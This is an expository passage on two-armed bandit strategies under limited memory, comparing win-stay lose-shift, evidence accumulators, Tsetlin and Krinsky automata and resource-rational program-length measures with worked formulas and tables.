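Researchers also looked for better rules based on the last few outcomes, a problem Robbins posed in 1956. In *The Robbins-Isbell Two-Armed-Bandit Problem with Finite Memory*, Smith and Pyke (1965) found rules uniformly better than the earlier ones. Samuels (1968), in *Randomized Rules for the Two-Armed-Bandit with Finite Memory*, then showed that adding randomness improved every rule proposed until then.

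Börgers and Morales (2004), in *Complexity Constraints in Two-Armed Bandit Problems*, explain why randomness can help a forgetful player when each arm's payoff is unknown but fixed. A player with a mediocre payoff would like to try the other arm once, but can't remember whether they already have. Trying it only occasionally, at random, limits how much they lose by repeating a failed experiment. But randomness doesn't always help. In a companion paper on win-or-lose arms that are perfectly negatively correlated, Börgers and Morales found that the best two-state strategy is to play whichever action was successful last time.

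The cap on performance also depends on the rule staying the same throughout the game. Cover had already proved that a player who remembers just two outcomes can approach the oracle's average reward if the rule can change with the trial number. A simpler change is to stop switching arms partway through the game. Jacko describes a 1969 proposal by the statistician Zelen to use win-stay lose-shift for about the first third of the game and then stay with the arm that has the higher average reward. The player needs to keep a tally of each arm's results, but only until that point.

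### Which arms suit the rule?

For a given pair of arms, where arm 1 is the better one, the long-run normalised value of win-stay lose-shift simplifies to

(q2 − q1) / (q1 + q2)

The numerator is the difference between the arms and the denominator is the sum of their loss probabilities, so the same difference helps the player more when losses are rare. In every row of the table below, the arms are 20 percentage points apart and the oracle wins 10 percentage points more often than a random player.

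| Win probabilities | Share of trials on the better arm | Long-run reward per trial | Normalised value for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 79% | 95% | 0.981 | 0.91 |
| 90% and 70% | 75% | 0.850 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 0.520 | 0.20 |
| 30% and 10% | 56% | 0.213 | 0.125 |

The player soon reaches an arm that almost never loses, and rarely leaves it. When both arms usually lose, the player switches on most trials, which is close to alternating between them. The same calculation for the uniform prior gives a long-run normalised value of 0.55 in rich environments and 0.17 in poor ones. The value is highest, at 0.61, when one arm wins more than half the time and the other wins less than half.

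Win-stay lose-shift can even be optimal in a long game if a single loss reveals which option now pays. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) studies a task in which one option always pays, the other never does, and the two swap roles from time to time. The paper points out that the first missing reward shows unambiguously that the options have swapped, so win-stay lose-shift earns the most reward possible. A player who waited for more evidence would lose more trials. In the 20-trial game, the arms are fixed but unreliable, so one loss is much weaker evidence and the player needs to weigh it against earlier outcomes.

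## What does a player gain by accumulating evidence from both wins and losses?

A player who uses win-stay lose-shift forgets every outcome but the last, and the simplest remedy is to keep score. Correa and colleagues found an accumulator that does this by searching automatically through short programs. A win adds a point to the arm just played, a loss adds a point to the other arm, and the player picks whichever arm has more points. If A is the arm the player tries first and B is the other, the player picks B whenever the scores are level after a trial.

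| Trial | Arm | Outcome | A's points | B's points | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Win | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | A | Loss | 1 | 1 | B (tie) |
| 3 | B | Loss | 2 | 1 | A |
| 4 | A | Win | 3 | 1 | A |
| 5 | A | Loss | 3 | 2 | A |
| 6 | A | Win | 4 | 2 | A |

The player leaves A after the loss on trial 2 but not after the loss on trial 5, when A is still a point ahead. Win-stay lose-shift would have switched both times. Staying after trial 5 is right because A then has two wins and two losses, for an estimate of 1/2, while B has one loss and an estimate of 1/3.

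Only the gap between the two scores affects the choice, so the player really needs to remember just one number. They don't need to know the prior or how many trials remain. The gap is A's surplus of wins over losses minus B's surplus. The Bayesian estimate from earlier, (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), also depends on the surplus, as a little rearranging shows:

estimate = 1/2 + (w − l) / (2(w + l + 2))

The accumulator compares wins minus losses (w − l) for the two arms, while the Bayesian estimate also divides this difference by the number of pulls plus two. Three more wins than losses is much stronger evidence that an arm is good after three pulls than after 13, but the accumulator gives both the same score.

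### Optimal for four trials, but not for five

In games of up to four trials, the accumulator is exactly optimal despite the missing division. It avoids both of the fourth-trial mistakes that leave win-stay lose-shift 1/45 of a win short of optimal. After two wins and a loss on A, A still leads by one point, so the player stays with A. After a loss on A and then a win and a loss on B, B leads by two points to one, so the player stays with B.

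The accumulator also benefits from breaking ties in favor of B. After a win and a loss on A with two trials left, trying B for the first time yields 0.033 more expected wins than staying with A, and the tie-break makes the player switch. If ties went to A, the accumulator would already fall short of the optimum in a four-trial game.

The same tie-break causes the first mistake, on the last trial of a five-trial game. Suppose A wins and then loses, B loses, and A loses again. The score is tied at two points each, so the player picks B. But A, with one win and two losses, has an estimated win probability of 2/5, while B, with a single loss, has an estimate of 1/3. Each arm has one more loss than it has wins, but this lowers the estimate less for A because A has been pulled more often. This history has probability 1/24 and the mistake reduces the chance of winning the last trial by 1/15, so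 the player gives up an average of 1/360 of a win per game. No other history in a five-trial game leads to a mistake.

In the search by Correa and colleagues, most of the strategies that beat the accumulator were minor variants of it. One gave more weight to outcomes on the arm the player tried second. For example, if outcomes on B count double, A leads three points to two after the history above, and the player correctly stays with A.

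### What happens in a long game?

While the player pulls an arm with win probability p, that arm's lead grows by one point with probability p and shrinks by one with probability 1 − p. The lead is therefore a random walk with an average drift of 2p − 1 points per trial. The arm tends to extend its lead if p is above 1/2 and to lose it if p is below 1/2.

If one arm wins more than half the time and the other less than half, the player settles on the better arm. The worse arm always loses any lead it has, and the better arm eventually takes a lead that it keeps. With win probabilities of 60% and 40%, the player pulls the worse arm an average of 12.5 times, however long the game lasts, and so gets 2.5 fewer wins than if it had always chosen the better arm. Win-stay lose-shift loses that many wins every 31 trials.

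When both arms are below 1/2, neither can hold a lead and the player keeps switching. A one-point lead shrinks by an average of 1 − 2p points per trial, so it lasts for an average of 1/(1 − 2p) trials. That is 5 trials for an arm that wins 40% of the time and 1.67 for one that wins 20%. With p1 for the better arm and p2 for the worse,

share of trials on the better arm = (1 − 2p2) / ((1 − 2p1) + (1 − 2p2))

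When the two arms win 40% and 20% of the time, a player who accumulates evidence from both wins and losses chooses the better arm on 75% of plays, compared with 57% for win-stay lose-shift. The player never settles on one arm, but stays longer on the better one because its lead in accumulated evidence lasts longer.

The accumulator's real weakness is a pair of good arms. Let x be the chance that an arm with p above 1/2 ever loses a one-point lead. It can lose the lead at once, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it wins and has a two-point lead, which it must lose one point at a time, with probability x². So

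x = (1 − p) + p x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p, and the smaller one is correct when p is above 1/2. An arm that wins 70% of the time therefore has a 3/7 chance of ever losing a one-point lead. If that arm is the worse of the two, the player may stay with it forever.

When the arms win 90% and 70% of the time, the accumulator settles on the better arm in 86% of games that start on it and 58% of games that start on the other, or 72% overall. Win-stay lose-shift does slightly better in the long run, playing the better arm on 75% of trials. Over 1,200 trials, the accumulator wins about 68 fewer times than the oracle, win-stay lose-shift 60 fewer and the optimal policy 2.5 fewer. The gap between the accumulator and win-stay lose-shift is wider when the arms win 99% and 79% of the time. Win-stay lose-shift then plays the better arm on 95% of trials, while the accumulator settles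 on it in only 70% of games.

This happens because the player never leaves an arm that has won more often than it has lost. In effect, they compare each arm with a 50% win rate, and they stay with an arm that comfortably beats that rate even if the other arm is much better. The very patient optimal player would leave an arm with nine wins and one loss to try a new one, but the accumulator would need at least eight more losses first.

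### How much is the tally worth?

Pairs of good arms make up only a quarter of games under the uniform prior, and the possible gain in them is small, because even the worse arm usually wins. Averaging the long-run results over the prior gives these normalised values, each on the scale for its own kind of game:

| Kind of game | Share of games | Win-stay lose-shift | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
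| Both arms above 1/2 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| One above, one below | 50% | 0.61 | 1 |
| Both arms below 1/2 | 25% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| All games | 100% | 0.545 | 0.895 |

The accumulator does better on average in all three kinds of game, even though it does worse with some pairs of good arms. Most of its advantage comes from games where one arm wins more than half the time and the other less than half, which are also the games where choosing well matters most.

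In a game of 20 trials the player has less time to settle. An exact calculation is still possible, because the player changes arms only when the losses on the current arm have built up far enough. Under the uniform prior, the chance that an arm's losses first exceed its wins by m on its nth pull is

m / (n(n + 1)) for n = m, m + 2, m + 4 and so on

For m = 1 this gives 1/2 for a loss on the first pull and 1/12 for a win followed by two losses. Summing over all the ways 20 trials can divide between the arms gives an average of 12.36 wins, a normalised value of 0.71.

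| Trials | Win-stay lose-shift | Accumulator | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.71 | between 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Long-run limit | 0.545 | 0.895 | 1 |

Remembering one number instead of only the last outcome adds two thirds of a win per game. This result also narrows the possible range for the optimal policy's average to between 12.36 and 12.73 wins, so the optimal player's full tally and planning can add at most 0.37 of a win to the accumulator's average.

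### How high does the player need to count?

In a game without end, keeping a full tally of wins and losses takes unlimited memory. Tsetlin (1961), in *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata*, began to study what machines with only a few memory states could do. His best-known design, which Nikhalat-Jahromi, Saghiri and Meybodi (2023) describe in *VDHLA*, has N states for each arm. A win moves the machine one state deeper into the current arm, unless it is already in the deepest state, and a loss moves it one state back. A loss in the shallowest state makes it switch arms.

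With N = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift. With no limit on N, it is the accumulator, apart from the choice of the first arm. For values of N in between, it is a tally that caps an arm's lead at N points.

With a cap of N, the average stay on an arm that wins with probability p and loses with probability q is

(1/q) × (1 + p/q + (p/q)² + … + (p/q)^(N − 1))

Comparing the stays on the two arms gives the share of trials that the better arm gets in the long run:

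| Win probabilities | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 79% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 90% and 70% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 72% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 40% and 20% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 75% |

In the top two rows, a player whose count is capped at two does far better than one whose count has no cap. A short run of losses is always enough to make the capped player leave the worse arm, however many wins it has had, and such a run is much rarer on the better arm. Without a cap, early wins on the worse arm may give it a lead that later losses never erase.

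A higher cap makes the player more accurate but slower to correct a mistake. A player stays on an arm that wins 70% of the time for an average of 11 trials with a cap of two, 72 with a cap of four and about 12,000 with a cap of ten. If the other arm wins 90% of the time, a player with a cap of ten would eventually spend almost all their time on it, but in a game of 20 trials, or even 1,200, the cap would rarely matter. Nikhalat-Jahromi and colleagues call the choice of cap the critical issue for such machines, and propose a second learner to adjust it during play.

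Raising the cap helps much less when both arms usually lose, because the machine rarely reaches the deeper states. If the arms win 40% and 20% of the time, the share of plays on the better arm never exceeds 75%, however high the cap. Varshavsky and Pospelov state more generally in *Puppets Without Strings* that Tsetlin's design approaches the best possible result as its memory grows only if the better arm loses no more than half the time.

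Another Soviet researcher, Krinsky, removed this condition by giving wins more weight. In his design a loss still moves the machine back by one state, but any win sends it straight to the deepest state. Varshavsky and Pospelov call this machine "trusting". The average stay on an arm becomes (1/q)^N, so the ratio of time on the better arm to time on the worse one is

(q2/q1)^N

This grows without limit as N rises, whatever the two win probabilities. With 40% and 20% arms and ten states per arm, Krinsky's machine plays the better arm on 95% of trials, compared with 75% for Tsetlin's. In *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms*, Zhang, Granmo and colleagues (2014) draw the same contrast between an automaton that treats wins and losses equally and one that gives wins much more weight.

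This is an argument for weighting wins more heavily, but mainly when the arms are poor. With ten states, the average stay on a 70% arm rises from 12,000 trials under Tsetlin's design to about 170,000 under Krinsky's. If the other arm wins 90% of the time, a player would need an extremely large number of trials to benefit from the guarantee.

Learners that store a probability of choosing each arm, instead of a tally, behave similarly. If wins and losses change that probability by equal fractions, the better arm's long-run average share of trials is q2/(q1 + q2), the same as under win-stay lose-shift. Narendra and Thathachar (1974) point out in *Learning Automata* that a learner that leaves the probability unchanged after a loss can get as close to the optimum as desired if its steps are small enough, but small steps make it slow as well.

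### What is another memory state worth?

Neither Soviet design makes the best possible use of its memory. Cover and Hellman proved that with m memory states, the odds of being on the better arm cannot exceed R^(m − 1) to 1, where R is the larger of p1/p2 and q2/q1. Each extra state multiplies the best possible odds by R. For arms that win 90% and 70% of the time, R is 3, so the limit is 3 to 1 with two states, 9 to 1 with three and 27 to 1 with four.

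Tsetlin's machine uses its states less efficiently. When the two win probabilities add up to 1, its odds of playing the better arm are R^N, and multiplying those odds by R takes two more states, one for each arm. With arms that win 60% and 40% of the time, its eight-state version plays the better arm on 84% of trials, while the limit for eight states is 94%.

To approach the limit, Cover and Hellman use a machine that counts only the more informative outcome, which is a loss if the win probabilities add up to more than 1 and a win if they add up to less. The machine picks either arm with equal probability in the middle states and favours one arm only in the two end states. So the best use of a small memory may well be to ignore either wins or losses, but which one depends on the arms. A player facing the uniform prior doesn't know in advance which to ignore, and that is a good reason to count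 both. Cover and Hellman also warn that their measure of memory leaves out the work of deciding how to move between states.

Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, prove that for almost any set of arms, every machine with finitely many states falls short of the oracle in the long run by some fixed amount per trial in at least one arrangement of those arms. Adding states can make this shortfall as small as the designer likes.

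The accumulator has an implicit standard of 50%, so it can accept a 70% arm even when a 90% arm is available. Liu and Halpern also propose a machine that addresses this problem by comparing each arm with an imaginary one whose win probability is the player's current aspiration. The aspiration starts high and falls only when every real arm has failed to meet it. A player who starts with an aspiration of 80% would probably reject the 70% arm and go on to find the 90% one.

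This machine keeps an arm for good once it has accepted it, so its designers make it quick to reject and slow to accept. They describe this as a negativity bias, combined with optimism about what the arms will offer. The machine is a counterexample to the idea that a limited memory always favours giving wins more weight, as Krinsky's similarly limited machine does.

Varshavsky and Pospelov describe an experiment that bears on how much memory people use. People chose between two buttons, one of which produced a rewarding click on 80% of presses and the other on 20%. They mostly pressed the better button but kept going back to the other one. The experimenters concluded that people behaved like Tsetlin's machine with one, two or three states per arm, which would press the better button on 80%, 94% or 98% of trials, respectively. The evidence is weak, since people may have returned to the worse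 button out of curiosity, or because they suspected that the odds had changed.

A short memory would be sensible if the odds did change. A player who had accumulated a lot of evidence for one arm would need many losses to notice that it had become the worse one. In computer simulations that Varshavsky and Pospelov report, the two arms swapped roles at random, and the best memory size was different for each rate of swapping.

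## How can a strategy's simplicity be weighed against the reward it earns?

Over 20 trials, win-stay lose-shift averages 11.70 wins and the accumulator 12.36. The accumulator is the better choice only if keeping the tally takes effort worth less than 0.66 of a win. Comparing the two requires measuring that effort and deciding how much reward a unit of it is worth.

### Resource-rational analysis

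Lieder and Griffiths propose a five-step procedure called resource-rational analysis. The researcher first describes the problem the mind has to solve, such as winning as often as possible in 20 trials. They then list the operations the mind can perform and the resources each one uses, and work out which algorithm best trades off performance against resource use. Finally, they compare that algorithm's predictions with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two differ.

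The main difficulty is deciding which mental operations the player can perform. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a mind that can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem. A player with such a mind could use the accumulator but couldn't calculate an arm's estimate from a beta distribution. Effort counts against a strategy only to the extent that it could have achieved something elsewhere, so a player with nothing else to think about should use a more demanding rule than one who is also holding a conversation.

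The procedure does not specify which algorithms to consider, so researchers who compare only the strategies they think of may miss a simpler or better one. Correa and colleagues address this by having a computer search a very large set of strategies.

### Strategies as short programs

In this method, a strategy is a program with four parts: the contents of memory before the game, the first choice, a rule for updating the memory after each trial, and a rule for choosing the next arm. The memory is a list of four numbers. Both rules can use its current contents, the last arm chosen and the outcome. The programming language contains the integers from 0 to 49, arithmetic, comparisons, an "if" operation, ways to read and change the list, and a few ways to pick an arm.

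The method also needs a prior over programs, separate from the prior over the arms' win probabilities. This prior comes from a grammar, a set of rules for building programs at random. The process starts with a blank, fills it with an operation that may add more blanks, and continues until none remain. Each random choice multiplies the program's probability by a number below 1, so longer programs are generally less probable. Numbers and inputs, which close a blank, are eight times as likely as operations that open new ones. From 1 upwards, each integer is half as likely as the one before, so writing 10 instead of 1 makes a program 512 times less probable.

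Each program π then gets a score:

score = βV(π) + log p(π)

V(π) is the program's expected reward and p(π) is its prior probability. The logarithm is negative, and it falls further below zero as the program gets longer. The weight β sets how much simplicity the player should give up for one more win. (It has nothing to do with the inverse temperature in softmax choice, for which β is also the usual symbol.)

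At β = 10, the accumulator's extra 0.66 of a win adds 6.6 to its score, so it beats win-stay lose-shift unless its program is more than e^6.6, or about 735, times less probable. Simplicity matters less as β grows, and at β = 30 the limit is about 400 million. As β approaches 0, only simplicity counts, and the highest-scoring program is a trivial one, such as always pulling the same arm.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. Correa and colleagues treat "this strategy is optimal" as an event whose probability is proportional to e^(βV), so strategies with higher V are more likely to be optimal. Multiplying this probability by a program's prior gives its posterior probability, up to normalization. The score is the logarithm of that product, up to a constant.

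### The search and its frontier

The language allows too many programs to check one by one, so the search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves between programs by small random steps. At each step, the computer proposes a change to the current program, such as swapping two inputs, deleting an operation or regrowing a branch. It accepts changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts changes that lower it. After correcting for changes that are easier to make than to undo, it accepts a fall of 2 about 14% of the time. Accepting some lower scores lets the search escape from a program that no single change can improve. Correa and colleagues ran five searches of 500,000 steps for each of six values of β between 10 and 3,000.

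The Pareto frontier consists of the programs, among the best 100 from each search, that no simpler program could match for reward. In order of increasing complexity, the frontier for the 20-trial game includes win-stay lose-shift, the accumulator, and small variants of the accumulator. Strategies that tallied only some of the outcomes earned less than the full accumulator.

A program can be on the frontier without having the highest score at any β. Suppose that three programs have log priors of −20, −30 and −40 and average 11.7, 11.8 and 12.4 wins. The middle program outscores the first only if β is above 100, and outscores the last only if β is below about 17. It is on the frontier because neither of the others is both simpler and wins more, but a player who trades simplicity for reward at a constant rate would never choose it. The frontier also includes only programs that the search found,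 and the search may have missed a simpler one.

### What counts as short?

The search found an odd way to write win-stay lose-shift. The arms are numbered 0 and 1, and the memory is a list that never changes, with 0 and 1 as its first two entries. After each trial the program copies the list, replaces the last arm's entry in the copy with the reward, and picks the arm with the highest entry, or the earlier arm if there is a tie.

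| Last trial | Copied list | Next arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 won | 1, 1 | 0 (tie) |
| Arm 0 lost | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Arm 1 won | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Arm 1 lost | 0, 0 | 0 (tie) |

A human programmer would probably use an "if" instead. One such version picks arm 1 if the last arm's number equals the last reward, and arm 0 otherwise. Counting each operation, number and input as one piece, this whole strategy takes 12 pieces and the program from the search takes 11, so the search ranks the 11-piece program higher even though it is less readable.

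That preference depends on details of the language. If ties went to the later arm, the shorter program would leave arm 0 after a win. If the language treated "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, as many languages do, the readable version would no longer need the "if" and would shrink to 9 pieces, making it the simpler of the two.

The accumulator's program has 15 pieces and uses the same trick. It gives a point to arm 1 when the last arm's number equals the last reward, which happens after a win on arm 1 or a loss on arm 0, and otherwise gives the point to arm 0. If the reward for a win were 5 instead of 1, this comparison would fail and the program would need to be longer, although people would hardly find the game more difficult.

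The language's arithmetic can also compare the arms' Bayesian estimates. The program can store each arm's wins and losses in the four memory slots, start every count at 1, and pick the arm with the higher product of its own wins and the other arm's losses. This takes 28 pieces, nearly twice as many as the accumulator, and can earn at most 0.37 more wins over 20 trials. With only three memory slots, the program would need a more complicated way to store the counts, so a strategy's simplicity also depends on the size of the memory.

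The mathematics of induction gives a more general reason to favour short programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system in which language models write Python programs that reproduce an agent's behaviour, with a preference for the shortest. The paper supports this preference with a theory by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, in which shorter programs have higher prior probability. The total error of an observer who predicts with this prior has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the data.

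In Solomonoff's theory, switching to another general-purpose language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little when there is plenty of data, but a difference of five pieces could make an 11-piece program longer than a 15-piece one. The theory also concerns an observer predicting behaviour, and it gives no reason to think that a strategy with a short program is easy for a player to carry out.

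### Counting states instead

The size of a strategy's memory gives another measure of simplicity. Liu and Halpern model a player as a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them, sometimes at random, after each outcome. The number of states is the measure of cost. The two measures give very different prices for the same strategies:

| Strategy | Pieces of program | States that are enough for 20 trials | Expected wins |
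|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 11 | 2 | 11.70 |
| Accumulator | 15 | 21 | 12.36 |
| Higher Bayesian estimate | 28 | 8,855 | at most 12.73 |

The accumulator's program is about a third longer than that of win-stay lose-shift, but the accumulator needs ten times as many states. In an endless game it would need infinitely many states, while its program would stay the same length. Conversely, a machine with only five states can need a relatively long program if its transitions follow no pattern, because the program has to spell out each one.

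Liu and Halpern designed their player for games with many arms. It tests each one against an imaginary arm whose win probability, the aspiration a, starts at 99.5%. After a real win, a counter goes up by one with probability 1 − a, the chance that the imaginary arm would have lost. After a real loss, it goes down by one with probability a. The player accepts the arm for good if the counter reaches 20 and moves on to the next arm if it reaches −3. Once every arm has failed, the aspiration drops by one percentage point and the tests start again.

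The high starting aspiration is this player's optimism bias, and the unequal thresholds are its negativity bias. An arm whose win rate equals the aspiration has only a 3/23 (13%) chance of passing. With an aspiration of 79.5%, an arm with a 90% win rate passes 92% of the time, and one with a 70% win rate passes about three times in 100,000. The high aspiration also adds to the negativity bias, because at 79.5% the counter responds to about 80% of losses but only 20% of wins.

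For 50 arms, this player has 115,000 states, which take only 17 bits to store. In simulations of 50,000 trials, it ended up with an arm whose win probability was on average 0.8 percentage points below the best, compared with 0.3 points for Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that needs unlimited memory. Cutting the number of states by lowering the rejection threshold makes the player even quicker to give up on an arm, so a tighter limit on memory strengthens its negativity bias.

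The design does not suit short games. With two arms it has 4,600 states, far more than the accumulator needs for 20 trials, yet it can't accept either arm before the game ends. It ignores nearly all wins and changes arms after about every third loss. Liu and Halpern also propose a rough first phase, in which a single counted loss rejects an arm. With two arms, play at the start of this phase is almost identical to win-stay lose-shift. The number of states therefore has to be judged against the length of the game.

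Limiting the number of states still leaves many good strategies. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) lists every distinct deterministic machine with up to five states for a two-armed bandit whose better arm changes from time to time. Win-stay lose-shift was the best two-state machine. Of the 268,536 machines, 4,230 earned more than it did, and only 58 of those approximated Bayesian updating. So a researcher who knows only that an animal's strategy is small and effective still knows little about how the animal treats wins and losses. Small changes to a good machine usually produced another good one, which suggests that evolution or trial and error could find such strategies.

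### Do players pay for complexity?

A player who uses the accumulator has to keep an accurate tally through every trial, but a measure based on program length does not include this work. Correa and colleagues suggest that a penalty for computation on each trial could favour strategies that require less computation on some trials, such as habits.

Program length also doesn't quite match the effort counted in resource-rational analysis, which the player makes every time they use a strategy. It is more like the effort of learning or storing the strategy, which the player makes once. Over 1,000 games of 20 trials, the accumulator earns about 660 more wins than win-stay lose-shift, but the player needs to learn it only once. β should therefore rise with the number of games the player expects to play. Win-stay lose-shift might be a reasonable choice for someone who plays a single game, but it is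 harder to justify for someone who plays regularly.

A researcher can avoid choosing β to fit the behaviour it is meant to justify by fixing its value and testing whether that value explains behaviour in different conditions. Correa and colleagues do something like this with an earlier experiment on people. After four forced trials on a two-armed bandit, participants made either one or six free choices, and they chose more randomly at first when they had six. Optimal play can't explain this, because an optimal player never chooses at random.

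In the explanation by Correa and colleagues, the player adds up the rewards from each arm and uses softmax choice. The totals grow during the game, so choices become less random even if the inverse temperature stays the same. In a six-choice game, the player can therefore use a smaller inverse temperature and still choose fairly consistently later. Smaller numbers are more probable under the grammar, which makes the program less complex. With β at 300 in both conditions, the best programs were more random at the start of the longer game, as people were. However, this result depends on treating larger numbers as more complex, which is plausible for a written program but has no clear counterpart in the brain.

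Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence. They trained learning algorithms under a limit on description length, and the algorithms' exploration matched people's in a two-armed bandit. Tightening the limit made the algorithms choose more like patients with brain lesions, and loosening it reproduced changes that come with cognitive development. This would be expected if people differ in how complex a strategy they can use. The evidence is still indirect, because a model can match people's choices without sharing their limits.

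Evidence from other tasks is also encouraging. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues asked people to use several features to judge which of two options was better. The vast majority used a simple rule when it was the best strategy for someone with limited computing resources. But they found mixed evidence in earlier studies that people use such rules, and most of the support came from experiments in which looking up information was costly. Lieder and Griffiths write, "It is too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

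To search for the programs that people and animals actually follow, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs to predict the choices of three species in a reward-learning task. For rats, the task was a two-armed bandit with drifting win probabilities. The resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models by human experts for all three species. This search scored programs by how well they predicted choices, whereas Correa and colleagues score them by how much reward they earn. A player's real strategy might predict choices well but earn little reward.

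Some of these searches also favour simplicity, but they measure it differently. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, a 2026 preprint, looks for short programs that fit the data well. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, penalise the number of parameters fitted to each person, so a long program with few parameters counts as simple. They tested their method on 386 people choosing among three options, one of which was rewarded 80% of the time and the others 20%, with the best option changing every 15 trials.

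The standard comparison model had separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. It scored 76.1 on a measure that combines fit with a penalty for parameters, where lower is better. Searches averaged 74.5 when they began with that model and 70.6 when they began without it. Starting from the assumption of asymmetric learning therefore seems to have made the searches less successful.

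Programs like these could help test whether people trade reward for simplicity. A researcher could take the program that best predicts a person's choices and check whether any simpler program would earn as much. The researcher would have to select programs by their predictions alone, because a search that favours short programs will tend to find them whether or not the brain limits complexity.

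## Can a player who ignores losses do well?

The accumulator gives a point to one arm or the other after every outcome. A simpler rule gives an arm a point when it wins and does nothing when it loses. Correa and colleagues found two of these reward-only accumulators. One always picks the arm with more wins, and the other picks at random but favours that arm. Over 20 trials, the deterministic version earns less than win-stay lose-shift and the random version earns a little more. The totals, probabilities and averages below are new calculations from the two programs, except where a source is named.

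### Always picking the arm with more wins

The deterministic program starts on one arm, A, and picks the other arm, B, whenever the scores are level after a trial. If A wins on the first trial, it leads by a point and keeps that lead for the rest of the game, because B could catch up only by winning and the program never picks it. If A loses, the scores are level and the program moves to B. It then stays there, because a win puts B ahead and a loss leaves the scores level. The program never changes arms after the second trial, even if B loses every time.

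Everything therefore depends on the first outcome. Half the time it is a win, and the player spends the rest of the game on an arm whose estimate is 2/3. Otherwise they spend it on the untried arm, whose estimate is 1/2. The chance of winning any later trial is

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

and the expected total over 20 trials is 1/2 + 19 × 7/12 = 11.58 wins. That is a normalised value of 0.475, compared with 0.511 for win-stay lose-shift.

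The rule is optimal for up to three trials, because a second change of arms gains nothing in such a short game. In longer games the player keeps collecting evidence but never acts on it, so the normalised value cannot exceed 0.5. Even this level of performance depends on how ties are broken. If ties went to A, the player would never leave A and would average 10 wins, the same as choosing at random.

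### How random choice helps

The other program keeps the same tally but chooses by softmax with an inverse temperature of 1. The player picks arm 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the number of wins on arm 1 minus the number on arm 2.

| Lead in wins | Chance of picking the leading arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The player keeps trying both arms until one wins, so they no longer get stuck on an arm that has never won. They can also recover from a misleading early win. Suppose one arm wins 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the worse arm happens to win on its first pull. The player still picks the better arm on 27% of trials. The better arm therefore wins on 24% of all trials and the worse arm on 7%, so the next win is more than three times as likely to come from the better arm.

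A player who ignores losses can still avoid a bad arm. A loss takes no points away from an arm, but it adds none either, so a bad arm's lead doesn't grow when it loses, and the better arm has a chance to catch up.

Correa and colleagues report that over 20 trials this rule has a modestly higher value than win-stay lose-shift. Its program has 11 pieces by the earlier count, making it no longer than the program for win-stay lose-shift. So it is a reasonable alternative for a player who cares about program length and reward.

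Ignoring losses is a poor choice for a very short game, however. After a win on the first trial, the player stays with probability 0.731, so the chance of winning the second trial is 0.731 × 2/3 + 0.269 × 1/2 = 0.622. After a loss, they pick either arm with equal probability, so the chance is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.417. These average 0.519, which gives a total of 1.019 expected wins over two trials, compared with 1.083 for win-stay lose-shift.

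| Trials | Reward-only softmax | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.019 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.557 | 1.667 |

A player using win-stay lose-shift reacts fully to the first outcome, while the softmax player needs several wins before their choices become reliable. By the third trial, the softmax player's chance of winning has risen only to 0.538, compared with 0.583 for win-stay lose-shift. The softmax player does better later on and has made up for the slow start by the end of a 20-trial game.

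### Counting only wins or only losses

To find out whether it is better to ignore losses or wins, Correa and colleagues checked every strategy in a small family instead of using their usual random search. Each strategy kept a tally for each arm. Some counted only wins, and the others subtracted a point from an arm's tally each time it lost. The strategies also differed in their starting conditions, their inverse temperature, and whether they chose deterministically or at random.

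The best strategy that counted wins was the softmax rule above, and the best that counted losses was win-stay lose-shift, which is deterministic. Correa and colleagues concluded that, within this family, a bias towards positive information is rational.

Win-stay lose-shift is nearly the same as Kelly's fewest-losses rule, so a player can reproduce it by tallying losses. The two rules match exactly if every tie goes to the arm the player tried first.

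A tally of losses has the opposite effect to a tally of wins. When an arm loses, the loss-only player picks it less often, which gives it fewer chances to lose. Neither arm's count of losses can get far ahead of the other's, so in the long run both arms lose about the same number of times. The better arm's share of trials is therefore q2/(q1 + q2), the same as under win-stay lose-shift. Choosing by softmax instead of deterministically doesn't change this long-run share, but it makes the first few choices worse.

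When an arm wins, the reward-only player picks it more often, which gives it more chances to win. Here randomness matters a great deal. With a very high inverse temperature, the player chooses at random until one arm wins and then stays on it. Arm 1 is the first to win with probability p1/(p1 + p2), so the long-run normalised value for a given pair, with arm 1 the better one, is

(p1 − p2) / (p1 + p2)

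This is the formula for win-stay lose-shift with win probabilities in place of loss probabilities. The uniform prior is symmetric between wins and losses, so the two formulas have the same average, 0.545. The player who stays on the first arm to win averages 11.59 wins over 20 trials, slightly fewer than a win-stay lose-shift player.

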